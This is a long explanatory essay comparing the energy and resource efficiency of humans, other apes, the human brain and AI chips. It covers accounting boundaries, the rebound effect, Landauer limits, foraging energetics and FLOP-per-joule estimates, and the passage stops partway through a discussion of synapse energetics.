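# Whether advanced AI would use resources more efficiently than humans, and how resource use compares across species

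## What it means to use resources efficiently

Resource efficiency is the useful output of a system divided by the energy or material used to produce it. For a lamp, this could be light per joule, and for a farm, food per hectare or per litre of diesel. People have begun to ask whether an advanced AI, meaning one that does intellectual work as well as a competent person or clearly better, would get more out of each joule and kilogram than humans do. The answer matters for forecasts of electricity demand, arguments about how fast AI could grow, and some older speculation about what intelligent civilisations do with the matter around them.

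One intuition is that a smarter agent wastes less and so needs little. In *The Goodness of the Universe*, the futurist Smart (2021) takes a strong form of this view, suggesting that advanced intelligence everywhere may turn to smaller and denser domains instead of spreading through outer space. The space-exploration site Centauri Dreams describes the same idea as a compression of space, time, energy and matter, which lets a civilisation "do more with less". In *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?*, McKibben relays a more practical version about data centres, that AI may keep getting more efficient and so need much less energy than forecast. The evidence he relays includes an Nvidia marketing executive's claim that running certain language models had become 100,000 times more efficient in a decade, though this is a vendor's figure.

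The other intuition is that something smarter than humans would use even more resources, because the smarter species has so far used more. The human brain takes 19 to 24% of the body's energy at rest, compared with 9 to 13% in chimpanzees, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*. When fuel and electricity are counted as well as food, people in the richest countries use nearly a hundred times as much energy per head as hunter-gatherers did.

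Both intuitions can be right, because one is about efficiency and the other is about total use. Total use is the amount of output multiplied by the energy each unit takes, so an agent that is ten times as efficient and produces a hundred times as much uses ten times the energy. "Wastes less" is a claim about efficiency, while "needs little" also assumes that the amount of output anyone wants stays roughly the same, which people who make the argument often leave unstated. The historical record shows total use rising, but this is compatible with every loaf and every calculation taking less energy over time.

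One can also defend "needs little" without appealing to efficiency. A paper discussed on Centauri Dreams argues that forecasts of civilisations capturing their star's whole output assume a fixed growth rate in energy use, and that civilisations wouldn't need that much energy even with substantial population growth. This argument depends on wants levelling off, so it could hold even if efficiency never improved again. Smart's point about density doesn't establish how much energy would be used in total either. The brain is about the densest form of intelligence known, and it uses roughly ten times as much energy per gram as the rest of the body, according to figures in *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*.

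### Power and energy

A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is a unit of power, the rate of energy use, equal to one joule per second. A watt-hour is the energy used in one hour at one watt, or 3,600 joules. Power multiplied by time gives energy, so a brain running at 20 watts uses 480 watt-hours in a day and about 175 kilowatt-hours in a year.

A good deal of writing on AI compares an amount of energy with a rate of energy use. *The Demon Hidden Behind Life's Ultra-Energy-Efficient Information Processing* (2025) puts the electricity for training GPT-3, an early large language model, on the scale of gigawatt-hours and compares this with the brain's steady 20 watts. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, open with the same contrast, megawatt-hours against 20 watts, although the rest of their paper is about careful accounting. Dividing a gigawatt-hour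 by 20 watts gives a length of time, not a ratio. A single brain could run on that much energy for 50 million hours, or about 5,700 years. Whether that is a lot depends on what a brain would get done in that time and what the model does once it is trained, both of which the comparison leaves out.

*Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) at least compares power with power, setting the megawatts used during AI training against the brain's 20 watts. One megawatt could power 50,000 brains. But this ratio doesn't measure relative efficiency, because it leaves out how long training lasts, how many people use the model afterwards, and the fact that a brain's 20 watts support learning and working at the same time.

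*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published estimates of the energy that AI systems use to serve requests, gives a rule for converting each user's daily energy use into demand on a power grid. Using 24 watt-hours a day means drawing one watt on average, so a billion people who each use that much draw one gigawatt. Bahi's example of a day's use includes twenty short chat answers, three answers from a model that reasons at length first, one long document, two images and one task handed to an agent (a model that works through many steps by itself). Together they use 176 watt-hours, which averages 7.3 watts per person, a bit more than a third of what the human brain draws. For a billion people, that is 7.3 gigawatts.

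### Where the counting stops

Every efficiency figure also depends on an accounting boundary, which determines what counts as an input. There are four natural places to draw this boundary for a person, and each has a rough counterpart for an AI system.

| Boundary | One person | An AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The part that computes | Brain: about 12 to 20 W | The chips that run the model |
| What keeps it running | Body: about 100 to 120 W | The data centre, with its servers, spare machines and cooling |
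| The supply chain | Food system: very roughly 1,500 W in the United States | Chip manufacture |
| The whole society | Over 10,000 W per head in the richest countries | The economy behind the chips |

Estimates of the brain's power use differ slightly by source. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* gives about 400 kilocalories a day, or 20 watts, while *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* uses 15 watts, and other estimates are around 12. These differences are small compared with the gap between the brain and the whole body, which uses about 120 watts on a diet of 2,500 kilocalories a day. The food estimate divides the roughly 500 gigawatts that the American food system consumes among 330 million people, and it leaves out the sunlight on the crops. Most of the 10,000 watts is what ecologists call extra-metabolic energy, the fuel and electricity that people use outside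 their bodies. For the same person, the figure in the bottom row is at least 500 times the one in the top row.

For AI, the best measurement of the inner boundaries comes from Google. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports metered energy use for the machines behind the Gemini assistant in May 2025. The median text prompt took 0.24 watt-hours, with 0.14 going to the specialised chips, 0.06 to the ordinary processors and memory beside them, 0.02 to idle machines kept ready for surges, and 0.02 to cooling and power conversion. A narrower method, closer to earlier studies, gave 0.10 watt-hours. The difference in boundary seems to explain only the drop from 0.24 to 0.14. The rest seems to come from sampling, because the narrower method included only the most efficient tenth of data centres.

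Data are scarcer for resources used further from the computation itself. Elsworth and colleagues counted hardware manufacture only as emissions and left out training. Bahi's database has 132 estimates with an energy value. Of these, 127 include the chips, only one fully includes idle capacity, and none of the per-task figures includes manufacture. The database has no column for the mines, power stations and staff behind the chips.

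Published figures for the energy used by a short chat answer range from 0.032 to 3.3 watt-hours, a factor of a hundred, even after Bahi adjusted them to a common boundary. The lowest figure is for a small open model, and the highest is an early estimate from 2023. Five estimates for ordinary production chat services agree within a factor of 1.8. So much of the apparent disagreement about AI's energy use comes from people measuring different things.

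Whether a person or a machine uses less energy can depend on where the boundary is drawn. Bahi estimates that one task handed to a coding agent uses 150 watt-hours, with a range of 60 to 290, and rates the agent figures as the least certain in the database. Suppose a programmer would need two hours for the same job. At 20 watts, the programmer's brain uses 40 watt-hours, well below the agent's 150. At 120 watts, the whole body uses 240, which is more than the agent. At 10,000 watts, the programmer uses 20,000 watt-hours, more than a hundred times as much as the agent. The arithmetic is correct in all three cases, but the last one counts the person's share of a whole society's energy use and nothing beyond the data centre for the machine. It also counts the machine's electricity towards the person's total, since national energy use includes data centres.

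The human body uses close to 100 watts whether or not its owner is programming, and the brain's power use hardly changes between rest and hard thought. One more task therefore takes very little extra energy for a person who is alive anyway. An average over the whole day measures something closer to the energy needed to sustain the person.

A similar reversal happened on the forum LessWrong. *No*, a post there, disputes the view that the brain thinks more efficiently than AI. It traces energy from sunlight through crops for the human and solar panels for the AI, and puts AI ahead by nearly two to one. A reader replied that only about a fifth of the body's energy goes to the brain, and counting only that share put the human ahead by nearly three to one. The author replied that end-to-end energy use is what matters. That seems right for measuring the energy needed to get work done, but the reader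 was asking how good a computer the brain is, and for that question it is fairer to count the brain alone. Another reply pointed out that an end-to-end count should also include the energy used to grow the human and build the chip factories.

Energy isn't the only input, and saving one resource can require more of another. Google often cools its data centres with water because that saves electricity, so a data centre can use energy more efficiently but water less efficiently.

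### When efficiency raises total use

Suppose a service answers a million questions a day at 1 watt-hour each, or 1 megawatt-hour a day. Its engineers double its efficiency, so each question takes half a watt-hour. If demand stayed the same, daily use would fall to half a megawatt-hour. But the answers are now cheaper, people find new uses for them, and demand triples. The service now uses 1.5 megawatt-hours a day, 50% more than before its efficiency doubled.

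When greater efficiency makes something cheaper, people use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. With 1.5 million questions in the example, half of the saving would have survived. At two million or more, none of it would, and the effect is usually called the Jevons paradox. Computing may have been near that point for a long time. The blog post *Energetics of the brain and AI* cites the rule that the energy cost of an operation halves every 1.57 years, and adds that computing capacity had grown at about the same pace. If so, the two trends would roughly cancel.

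Growth in use counts as rebound only if it follows from the efficiency gain, and use can also grow because the product got better or more people heard of it. The unit of output can change as well. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in a year. But Bahi's reference value for an answer with extended reasoning is about 14 times that for a short chat answer, so a user who moves from one to the other is getting a different kind of output. Establishing whether AI as a whole has rebounded therefore requires evidence on total demand as well as figures per prompt.

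### The physical floor

Physics puts a lower limit on the energy that computing must turn into heat, though it applies to a rather peculiar unit. The Landauer limit is the least energy that must become heat when a machine erases one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0. Going from two possible states to one lowers the entropy of the memory by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the erasure must release enough heat to raise the entropy of the surroundings by at least that much. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule would be enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures at this limit, which Takahashi and Hayashi describe as far above anything current hardware reaches. The limit is proportional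 to temperature, so it is lower for a colder machine.

*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) gives the actual energy a computation uses as F × N × kT ln 2, where kT ln 2 is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, N is the smallest number of irreversible bit operations the computation needs, and F is the overhead of the actual hardware, which is much larger than 1. Better chips lower F, and better algorithms can lower N. To derive a minimum power for a given level of intelligence, Perrier has to assume that intelligence is at most proportional to the number of irreversible operations, and concedes that it is unclear how far this generalises. Without some assumption of that sort, the limit gives the minimum energy per erased bit but not how many erasures a proof or a diagnosis requires.

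Reversible computing would avoid erasing bits by arranging each step so that the machine can recover the step's inputs from its outputs. The Landauer limit would then no longer apply to every operation. Takahashi and Hayashi warn that such a machine can seem to store information using almost no energy if it draws on a supply of blank memory and nobody counts the energy used to blank it.

### Choosing the output

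Perrier measures the numerator, intelligence, as a weighted sum of scores on a chosen list of tasks. Takahashi and Hayashi prefer two separate measures: how many bits a system learns about its environment per joule, and how much control it gains over that environment per joule. They state that the numbers hold only relative to a chosen benchmark. The ranking of two systems could reverse with different tasks or weights, so there is no general "intelligence per joule" for a person or a model.

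Comparisons between animals, people and machines mostly use simpler outputs. For apes and foragers, the output is food, measured against the energy they spend getting it. For brains and chips, it is computation, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or multiplication. For workers and AI models, it is completed tasks, such as a page of text or a working program. For an AI that expands, it is growth, meaning the new capacity it can build from the energy and material it takes in. For people, animals and perhaps digital minds, it is well-being.

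## Humans compared with other animals

If intelligence made a species efficient, humans should get more food than other apes for each calorie they spend finding it. Humans use less energy per kilometre to walk than chimpanzees do, and they also use tools, cook and help one another. The most detailed comparison so far suggests that these advantages mainly reduced the time needed to get food, although anthropologists have generally assumed that they reduced the energy needed.

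### Getting food

*The energetics of uniquely human subsistence strategies* (Kraft, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2021) compares wild orangutans, gorillas and chimpanzees with two human groups. The Hadza of Tanzania hunt and gather, while the Tsimane of Bolivia forage and also farm small plots cleared from the forest. For each group, the researchers calculated the food energy gained per unit of energy spent getting it (efficiency) and the food energy gained per hour (speed).

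The human data came from long records of the food people brought in and tens of thousands of spot checks of what people were doing at a given moment. Fourteen Hadza and twelve Tsimane volunteers also wore a portable device that measured their oxygen use while they dug, chopped or walked. Multiplying the energy each task takes by the time people spend on it, and subtracting what the body would have used at rest, gives the energy people use each day to get food.

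For the apes, the researchers multiplied the distances that wild apes walk and climb by the energy used per unit of distance. They inferred food intake instead of measuring it. Adult apes hardly store or share food, so over time they must eat about as much energy as they burn. The researchers estimated the energy burned using data from zoo and sanctuary apes, adjusted to the body weights of wild ones.

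| | Great apes | Foragers | Forager-farmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy spent getting food (kcal a day) | Females 76–168, males 152–293 | Hadza women 474, men 709 | Tsimane women 253, men 603 |
| Hours spent (per day) | 7–8 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Food energy gained (kcal a day) | 1,180–3,506 | 3,061 | 7,520 |
| Food energy gained per hour (kcal) | About 150–500 | 729 | 2,162 |
| Energy gained per unit spent | About 8–16 | About 5–16 (both groups) | About 5–16 (both groups) |

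The human figures in the first and last rows are for the Hadza and Tsimane. Those in the middle three rows are averages from a wider database of 14 hunter-gatherer and 22 forager-farmer societies. The hourly figures for apes are the daily intakes in Kraft's supplementary tables divided by 7 to 8 hours. Only male gorillas, which weigh about 170 kg, exceed about 260.

Humans spend more energy on getting food than any other ape. A Hadza man spends 709 kilocalories a day on it, more than twice the highest average for other apes. He also gets more food, so his ratio of energy gained to energy spent is about the same as theirs. Both ratios are low compared with those of most vertebrates, which gain more than 40 units of energy for each one they spend. Humans do gain more energy per hour than other apes, and farming increases the difference. In societies that both farm and forage, gardening brought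 in about 6,400 kilocalories an hour on average, compared with about 980 for hunting and 520 for fishing.

The time saving is less clear than the table suggests. The hours for the wider database mostly leave out eating, toolmaking and fetching firewood and water, while most of an ape's 7 to 8 hours goes on eating. Kraft and colleagues use a fuller definition for the Hadza, under which men work about 50 hours a week and women about 40, or roughly 7 and 6 hours a day. The men therefore save little time compared with an ape, but they produce a surplus. A 40-year-old Hadza man brings in about twice the energy he uses, and a male chimpanzee would need to forage for 14.3 hours a day to do the same. The surplus feeds children and pregnant or nursing women, and sharing food also makes up for the many days when a hunter comes back with nothing.

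In walking, for example, humans have used greater efficiency to cover more distance rather than to save energy. A human uses about 0.39 kilocalories per kilogram per kilometre, 63% less than the 1.06 a chimpanzee uses on two legs. At that rate, a 50 kg human who walked only the 2.5 km a day that a chimpanzee does would save about 80 kilocalories a day. But Hadza men walk about 14 km a day, which takes about 270 kilocalories at 50 kg, roughly double what 2.5 km would take at the chimpanzee's rate.

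Kraft and colleagues liken this to the Jevons paradox. The parallel is loose because comparing two living species can't establish that energy-efficient walking caused the longer walks, though it probably made them possible.

The finding of similar efficiency also depends on which energy is counted. Kraft and colleagues count only energy that passes through the body, which leaves out the wood that people burn. They put the ratio of energy used outside the body to food energy at under 5 for hunter-gatherers and over 90 for highly industrialised societies. Even at a ratio of 1, someone who eats 2,500 kilocalories a day would also burn 2,500 kilocalories of fuel, several times what a Hadza man uses to get his food. If that fuel were counted, humans would look much less efficient than apes. The study also leaves out the energy used in digestion, which understates human efficiency relative to apes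 because cooked food takes less energy to digest.

The inferred ape diets are another weak point. Researchers who watched wild apes feeding generally estimated higher intakes, which would make apes more efficient relative to humans. Kraft and colleagues report that humans still get more energy per hour under these estimates. That seems right for the averages, but the highest estimate, about 9,200 kilocalories a day for male mountain gorillas, would put those animals well above the average hunter-gatherer on that measure. Kraft and colleagues distrust such estimates because errors in bite counts, food composition and digestibility multiply.

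### A faster metabolism

Energy spent on foraging is only part of what a body uses. To ask whether humans use a lot of energy overall, one needs to know what a mammal of their size would normally use. Large animals use more than small ones in total but less per kilogram. Kleiber's law, after the physiologist Max Kleiber, gives a mammal's resting power as roughly

P ≈ 3.4 × M^0.75

where P is in watts and M is mass in kilograms. For a 70 kg mammal, M^0.75 is about 24.2, so P is about 82 watts.

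Yegian, Heymsfield and colleagues (2024), in *Metabolic scaling, energy allocation tradeoffs, and the evolution of humans' unique metabolism*, built a more careful baseline. They collected resting energy use for 476 species of legged mammals and total energy use for 96, then fitted curves that allow for body mass, climate and how closely the species are related. Their curve for total use is

E = 1016 × M^0.72 × 10^(−0.0132T)

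where E is in kilojoules a day and T is the average temperature of the animal's habitat in degrees Celsius. Temperature matters because a body has to get rid of the heat it produces, which is harder in a hot place. For a 47 kg mammal at 28 °C, the curve gives about 6,900 kilojoules, or 1,660 kilocalories. Dividing measured use by expected use, with a further correction for body fat (which uses little energy), gives a quotient that equals 1 for a typical mammal.

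Chimpanzees have a total quotient of 0.96, close to the expected value. They use a lot of energy at rest (1.48) but offset it by moving little (0.49 for activity). The Hadza have a total quotient of 1.42, with 1.64 at rest and 1.24 for activity. Other primates therefore seem to have a fixed total, so that using more energy at rest leaves less for activity, while humans have raised both. Yegian and colleagues suspect that cooling made this possible, since humans lost their fur and have about ten times as many of the sweat glands used for cooling.

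The chimpanzees lived in zoos and sanctuaries and may have been less active than wild ones, but even if wild chimpanzees were 50% more active, their activity quotient would reach only 0.74. Yegian and colleagues estimated the Hadza's resting energy use from body size, so the split between energy used for rest and for activity is less certain than the total.

Studies also disagree about whether Western populations use less energy than foragers. *Hunter-Gatherer Energetics and Human Obesity* finds that foragers probably needed no more energy a day than Western populations do now. Yegian and colleagues estimate that Americans use 14% less energy than the Hadza in total and 30% less on activity. Much of the disagreement seems to come from how the studies correct for body size, fat and climate. It matters little for the comparison with apes, because Americans, at 1.20, are still well above chimpanzees.

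The quotients measure total use, so they can't tell us whether humans use their larger budget well.

### What a brain costs

Neurons seem to use similar amounts of energy in large and small brains. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) combined neuron counts with measurements of glucose use in the awake brains of mice, rats, squirrels, macaques, baboons and humans. The number of neurons varied about 1,200-fold across these species, but glucose use per neuron varied by a factor of only 1.4 and didn't rise or fall with brain size. This gives little support to the idea that evolution made room for large brains by reducing the energy each neuron needs, or that larger brains have larger neurons that use more.

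This gives a rule of about 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons. A rat's 200 million neurons would need 1.2 kilocalories a day, a macaque's 6.4 billion 38, and a human's 86 billion 516. (The human figure works out at 25 watts, a bit above the usual estimates.) On this evidence, humans have more neurons, each using about the usual amount of energy, and this is enough to explain why the brain uses such a large share of the body's energy at only 2% of its mass.

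The rule comes from only six species of rodents and primates, and it averages over very different cells. A neuron in the cerebral cortex uses at least ten times as much energy as one in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The average works across species because the ratio of neurons between the two parts is fairly steady, and it could fail for an animal with a different ratio. Energy per neuron also doesn't measure how much computation a neuron does.

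Larger brains also put more strain on an animal's energy budget. According to *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, a mammal brain 100 times as large uses about 50 times as much energy, while a body 100 times as large uses only about 31 times as much. A lineage whose brains keep getting larger therefore has to find more food or use less energy for other things.

Humans seem to have fuelled their larger brains mostly by finding more food. Lewis, in *Study: Faster Metabolism Boosted Human Brains*, reports that people burned 400 to 820 kilocalories a day more than other great apes. By Herculano-Houzel's rule, an orangutan brain uses about 180 kilocalories a day, assuming it has a third as many neurons as a human brain, so the human brain needs about 340 more. The extra energy would cover this, though it also has to support a more active life and having children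 closer together.

Researchers still dispute how early humans got enough food to support a large brain. Earlier work that Herculano-Houzel co-wrote estimated that they would have had to forage for more than nine hours a day to feed a large brain and body on raw food, which would make cooking close to essential. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* estimates five to six hours, which would be manageable without fire. Under either estimate, early humans needed more food to support a larger brain.

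### Crowding and energy use

Everything so far concerns energy used inside the body. Humans differ from other animals much more when fuel and electricity are included, and the difference shows in how closely people live together.

In most of the animal world, larger species live at lower densities. A species 16 times as heavy as another needs about 8 times as much energy per animal by Kleiber's law, but a given area supports only about one-eighth as many of them. Populations of large and small species therefore use roughly the same energy per square kilometre, a pattern ecologists call the energetic equivalence rule. The rule holds well across 74 species of plant-eating land mammals, whose density is almost exactly inversely proportional to the energy each animal needs.

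Hunter-gatherers use about 120 watts each and live more sparsely than the rule predicts for a mammal of their size. City dwellers use far more energy per person, yet live at up to 10,000 times the density of hunter-gatherers. Dhaka has 44,000 people per square kilometre, while the densest known population of wild rodents, a population of voles, reaches about 34,000 animals per square kilometre.

Kleiber's law can put the energy figure in terms of body size. To find the mammal that would need 10,000 watts, the figure for a person in the richest countries, one solves 10,000 = 3.4 × M^0.75:

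M = (10,000 / 3.4)^(4/3) ≈ 42,000 kg

This is 42 tonnes, about the mass of seven African elephants. By the density rule, animals that heavy should live at less than a hundredth of the population density of 70 kg animals.

The 42 tonnes is a rough figure. Keeping 82 watts for a 70 kg mammal but using the exponent of 0.72 from Yegian and colleagues gives 55 tonnes. The estimate also compares an animal's resting use, which Kleiber's law describes, with the 10,000 watts that covers everything a person uses. An animal whose total use is twice its resting use would need to weigh only about 17 tonnes to match that.

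The density figures also need care, because they take the densest city in each of 163 countries and assume that its residents use the national average amount of energy per person. Cities also import nearly all their food and fuel, while a herd of deer lives off the land it occupies. Cities use between about 10⁵ and 10⁸ watts per square kilometre, and the plants on an average square kilometre of land store about 10⁵ watts in new growth. Cities can reach the upper end of that range only by drawing on land elsewhere and on fossil fuels, which formed from plants and other organisms that grew in the distant past.

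### The share of plant growth

Ecologists measure how much people draw on the land by estimating human appropriation of net primary production. Net primary production is the new plant matter that grows in a year, after the plants' own energy use. *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* defines human appropriation as the plant matter that people harvest or kill during harvest, plus the growth lost because fields or towns have replaced more productive vegetation. Dividing that sum by what would grow if nobody used the land gives the human share.

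Krausmann and colleagues estimated in 2013 that this share rose from about 13% in 1910 to about 25% in 2005. Population nearly quadrupled over the same period, so appropriation per person fell by about half. Farmers got much more out of each hectare, but the total still doubled because there were so many more people. Since the share took most of a century to double, today's figure is unlikely to be far from a quarter.

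The food people eat accounts for only a small part of the plant growth they use or prevent. Encyclopedia.pub puts the yearly growth of land plants at about 18.6 × 10²⁰ joules. Eight billion people using 120 watts each need about 0.3 × 10²⁰ joules a year, or 1.6% of that. The rest of the human share goes into animal feed, timber, fibre, crop residues and losses, or never grows because of how people use the land. The same source puts commercial energy use at 6 to 7 × 10²⁰ joules a year, about a third of the energy all land plants store in that time.

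### Energy flow per gram

In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson proposes a general law that energy rate density, the energy that flows through a system each second divided by its mass, rises with complexity. He estimates it at about 0.0002 watts per kilogram for the Sun, 0.1 for plants, 2 for the human body, 15 for the brain and 50 for modern society. If the pattern continued, one would expect a mind beyond the human level to have a higher energy rate density still.

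But Chaisson's measure describes how intensely a system uses energy, not what the system achieves with it. If two lamps have the same mass and give the same light, but one draws 60 watts and the other 10, the 60-watt lamp has six times the energy rate density. Replacing it with the more efficient lamp would count as a step down. A system's energy rate density could rise because it does more, because it does the same thing less efficiently, or because it is lighter.

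The animal data also fit poorly with Chaisson's idea that more complex things use more energy per gram. Since larger mammals use less energy per kilogram, a 20-gram mouse at rest should use nearly eight times as much per gram as a 70 kg mammal. Its brain tissue uses almost three times as much glucose per gram as a human's, according to Herculano-Houzel's figures, because mouse neurons sit closer together. Few people would call the mouse brain more complex. Chaisson can answer that he is comparing broad classes and expects exceptions within them, but the question about AI is a comparison within a class, between one kind of mind and another. His figure for society also divides energy use by the mass of the people alone. It would be much lower if it included the mass of the buildings and machines that use most of the energy.

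### From one lineage to designed minds

Human history is the main evidence that smarter agents end up using more resources, and it is a single case. Large brains, sweating, cooking, food sharing and long childhoods developed together, so it is hard to say how much of the rise in energy use is due to intelligence. The timing also counts against a simple link. Hunter-gatherers had brains like ours but lived at lower population densities than other mammals of their size. The rise to 10,000 watts per person took place within the last 10,000 years, mostly since the Industrial Revolution, and brains did not grow during it. One could reply that only an intelligent species could have developed the technology, so intelligence may be necessary for very high energy use without being sufficient. An advanced AI would arrive in a world that already has power stations, so the long delay in humans is weak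 evidence that an AI would be slow to use more energy.

Natural selection rewards leaving descendants, which doesn't always favour saving energy, as Kraft explains in *All in a Day's Work* (Estrada, 2021). Warm-blooded animals use far more energy than cold-blooded ones and do well by turning it into offspring. An AI needn't have any drive to reproduce, and its developers could in principle give it a task that ends.

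In foraging theory, an animal with plenty of energy to spare does best by maximising its net gain per hour, while one near the limit of what it can digest or spend may do better by maximising efficiency. The same seems to hold for a company or an AI system. If delay costs more than electricity, it makes sense to use extra electricity to finish sooner, and if electricity is scarce, it makes sense to economise. Human foragers may be a fair guide to an AI when delay costs more than electricity, but a poor one when electricity is scarce.

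The link between brain size and energy use is probably the part of the animal comparison that applies least to AI. Herculano-Houzel's six species all inherited the same basic kind of cell, so a larger brain needed proportionally more energy. Engineers can replace a machine's basic components, so a machine can grow while using less energy per operation.

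## The human brain compared with computer chips

Engineers can keep replacing a machine's components with better ones until they reach physical limits. How far machines could surpass brains therefore depends on how close brains already are to those limits. Estimates of the gap range from a factor of about ten to a factor of half a million, largely because people compare the brain with different limits.

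### How much computing a brain does

Comparing brains with chips requires a figure for the brain in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), the unit chipmakers use. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and estimated how powerful a computer would have to be to do whatever a brain can do.

Carlsmith relies mostly on estimating the computation needed to model the brain's own mechanisms. Much of this computation is for modeling synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. For instance, if 10¹⁴ synapses each pass one signal a second, and modeling each signal takes 10 FLOP, modeling them all would take 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Nobody knows these inputs well, and he finds estimates between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible.

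His other methods serve mainly as checks. One scales up to the whole brain from the retina or the visual cortex, which artificial networks already imitate to some degree. He gives this less weight because it is unclear what the visual cortex is doing, and the retina may not resemble the rest of the brain. He only briefly covers another method, which uses the rate at which information moves around the brain.

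The remaining method uses the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, to set a ceiling on the brain's computation. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more operations per second than that. The ceiling is very loose. Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith at the time, and its notes on a conversation with the physicist Jared Kaplan compare the ceiling to using the world's population to cap the number of fraudulent votes in an American election. Kaplan still found it a useful answer to people who think the brain's computation could be almost any size.

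Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. The 10¹⁵ figure is an estimate of the computing power that would suffice, not of the number of operations the brain performs each second, and a more efficient program might need less.

Dividing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by the brain's 20 watts gives 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Nvidia's B200 is an AI accelerator, a chip specialised for running neural networks, and is in wide use in 2026. Nvidia rates it at 1,000 watts and about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or twice that speed in less precise 8-bit arithmetic.

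| | FLOP/s | Watts | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, low estimate | 10¹³ | 20 | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| Brain, central estimate | 10¹⁵ | 20 | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Brain, high estimate | 10¹⁷ | 20 | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Nvidia V100 (2017) | 10¹⁴ | 300 | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| Nvidia B200, 16-bit | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 1,000 | 2.3 × 10¹² |
| Nvidia B200, 8-bit | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1,000 | 4.5 × 10¹² |

On the central estimate, the brain gets 11 to 22 times as many operations from a joule as the B200. If matching the brain takes only 10¹³ FLOP/s, the B200 is already 5 to 9 times as efficient as the brain; if it takes 10¹⁷, the brain is 1,100 to 2,200 times as efficient as the B200. The brain is probably more efficient, but the uncertainty about how much computation it takes to match the brain is much larger than the difference between successive generations of chips.

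The gap is smaller if one counts the whole body and the whole data centre. A body uses about six times as much power as its brain, while a data centre uses about 1.7 times as much as its AI chips alone, according to Google's figures for its Gemini assistant. Including this extra power reduces the brain's lead over the 8-bit chip from eleven to one to about three to one. On the other hand, Nvidia's ratings are peak speeds, and real programs reach only part of those speeds.

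### A factor of half a million

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, estimates that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature. He reasons that a nerve signal travels as ions (charged atoms) flood across the cell's membrane, and the cell must then pump thousands of them back across each stretch of membrane before it can fire again. The enzyme that makes the cell's fuel may be close to 100% efficient, but evolution has had over 1.5 billion years to work on it. Jacob Cannell, a programmer who has worked on graphics chips and deep learning, quotes this argument in order to dispute it in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023).

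A simple calculation can give a gap of this size. At 20 watts and 10¹⁵ operations a second, the brain uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, about 7 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. If each operation had to erase about a dozen bits, the ratio would fall to about Yudkowsky's figure.

Physicists who spoke to Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, also doubted that the brain is near the Landauer limit, or gave reasons to doubt it. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel calls it very unlikely, and mentions cases where living things use chemical gradients of billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), however, Wolpert presumes that evolution has highly optimised the brain's thermodynamic efficiency, because the brain uses so much energy. Both could be right, since evolution may have brought the brain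 close to the best that cells can do, which may still be far from the physical limit.

Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) argues that the brain is near the practical limit of efficiency and explains why this matters for AI. If the brain were six orders of magnitude from the limit, hardware could keep improving at the usual pace for perhaps two decades after matching it. An AI that designed its own hardware might make those improvements much faster, a possibility known as a hard takeoff. If the brain is already near the limit, a machine that matches it will have used up most of the available improvement, so further progress should be slower.

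### Reliable bits, wires and synapses

Cannell's argument starts with reliability. A computer stores a bit by keeping something in one of two states, separated by an energy barrier. If the barrier is low, random motion from heat can flip the bit. The Landauer minimum at room temperature is about 0.018 electronvolts (an electronvolt, or eV, is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules). By his figures, a switch that uses 0.02 eV fails 49% of the time, which is close to chance. At 0.1 eV the error rate falls to about 1%. For dependable switching he allows 1 eV, more than 50 times the Landauer minimum.

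Cannell then applies this to wires, which take up most of the volume of both brains and chips. He models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, roughly the smallest size at which an electron can represent a bit. Each tile copies the bit to the next, which takes as much energy as a reliable switch. At 1 eV per nanometre, moving a bit one millimetre takes about 100 femtojoules. With less reliable tiles and a lot of error correction, it takes about 10 femtojoules. Wires in real chips fall within this range, which Cannell takes as strong support for the model.

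His figures for the brain imply about a billion metres of nerve fibre carrying around 10 bits a second. The wiring would then need at least a watt for reliable signals, or a tenth of a watt for unreliable ones.

That leaves the synapses. Cannell treats a signal through a synapse as roughly one multiplication, of the incoming signal by the strength of the connection. A chip multiplies digital numbers, but a synapse works in analogue form, so its answer is an amount of electric charge. This amount varies at random because it is made up of separate particles. With N particles, the typical variation is about √N, so one can tell apart only about √N different levels. Eight-bit precision means 256 levels, which takes roughly

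N ≈ 256² ≈ 65,000

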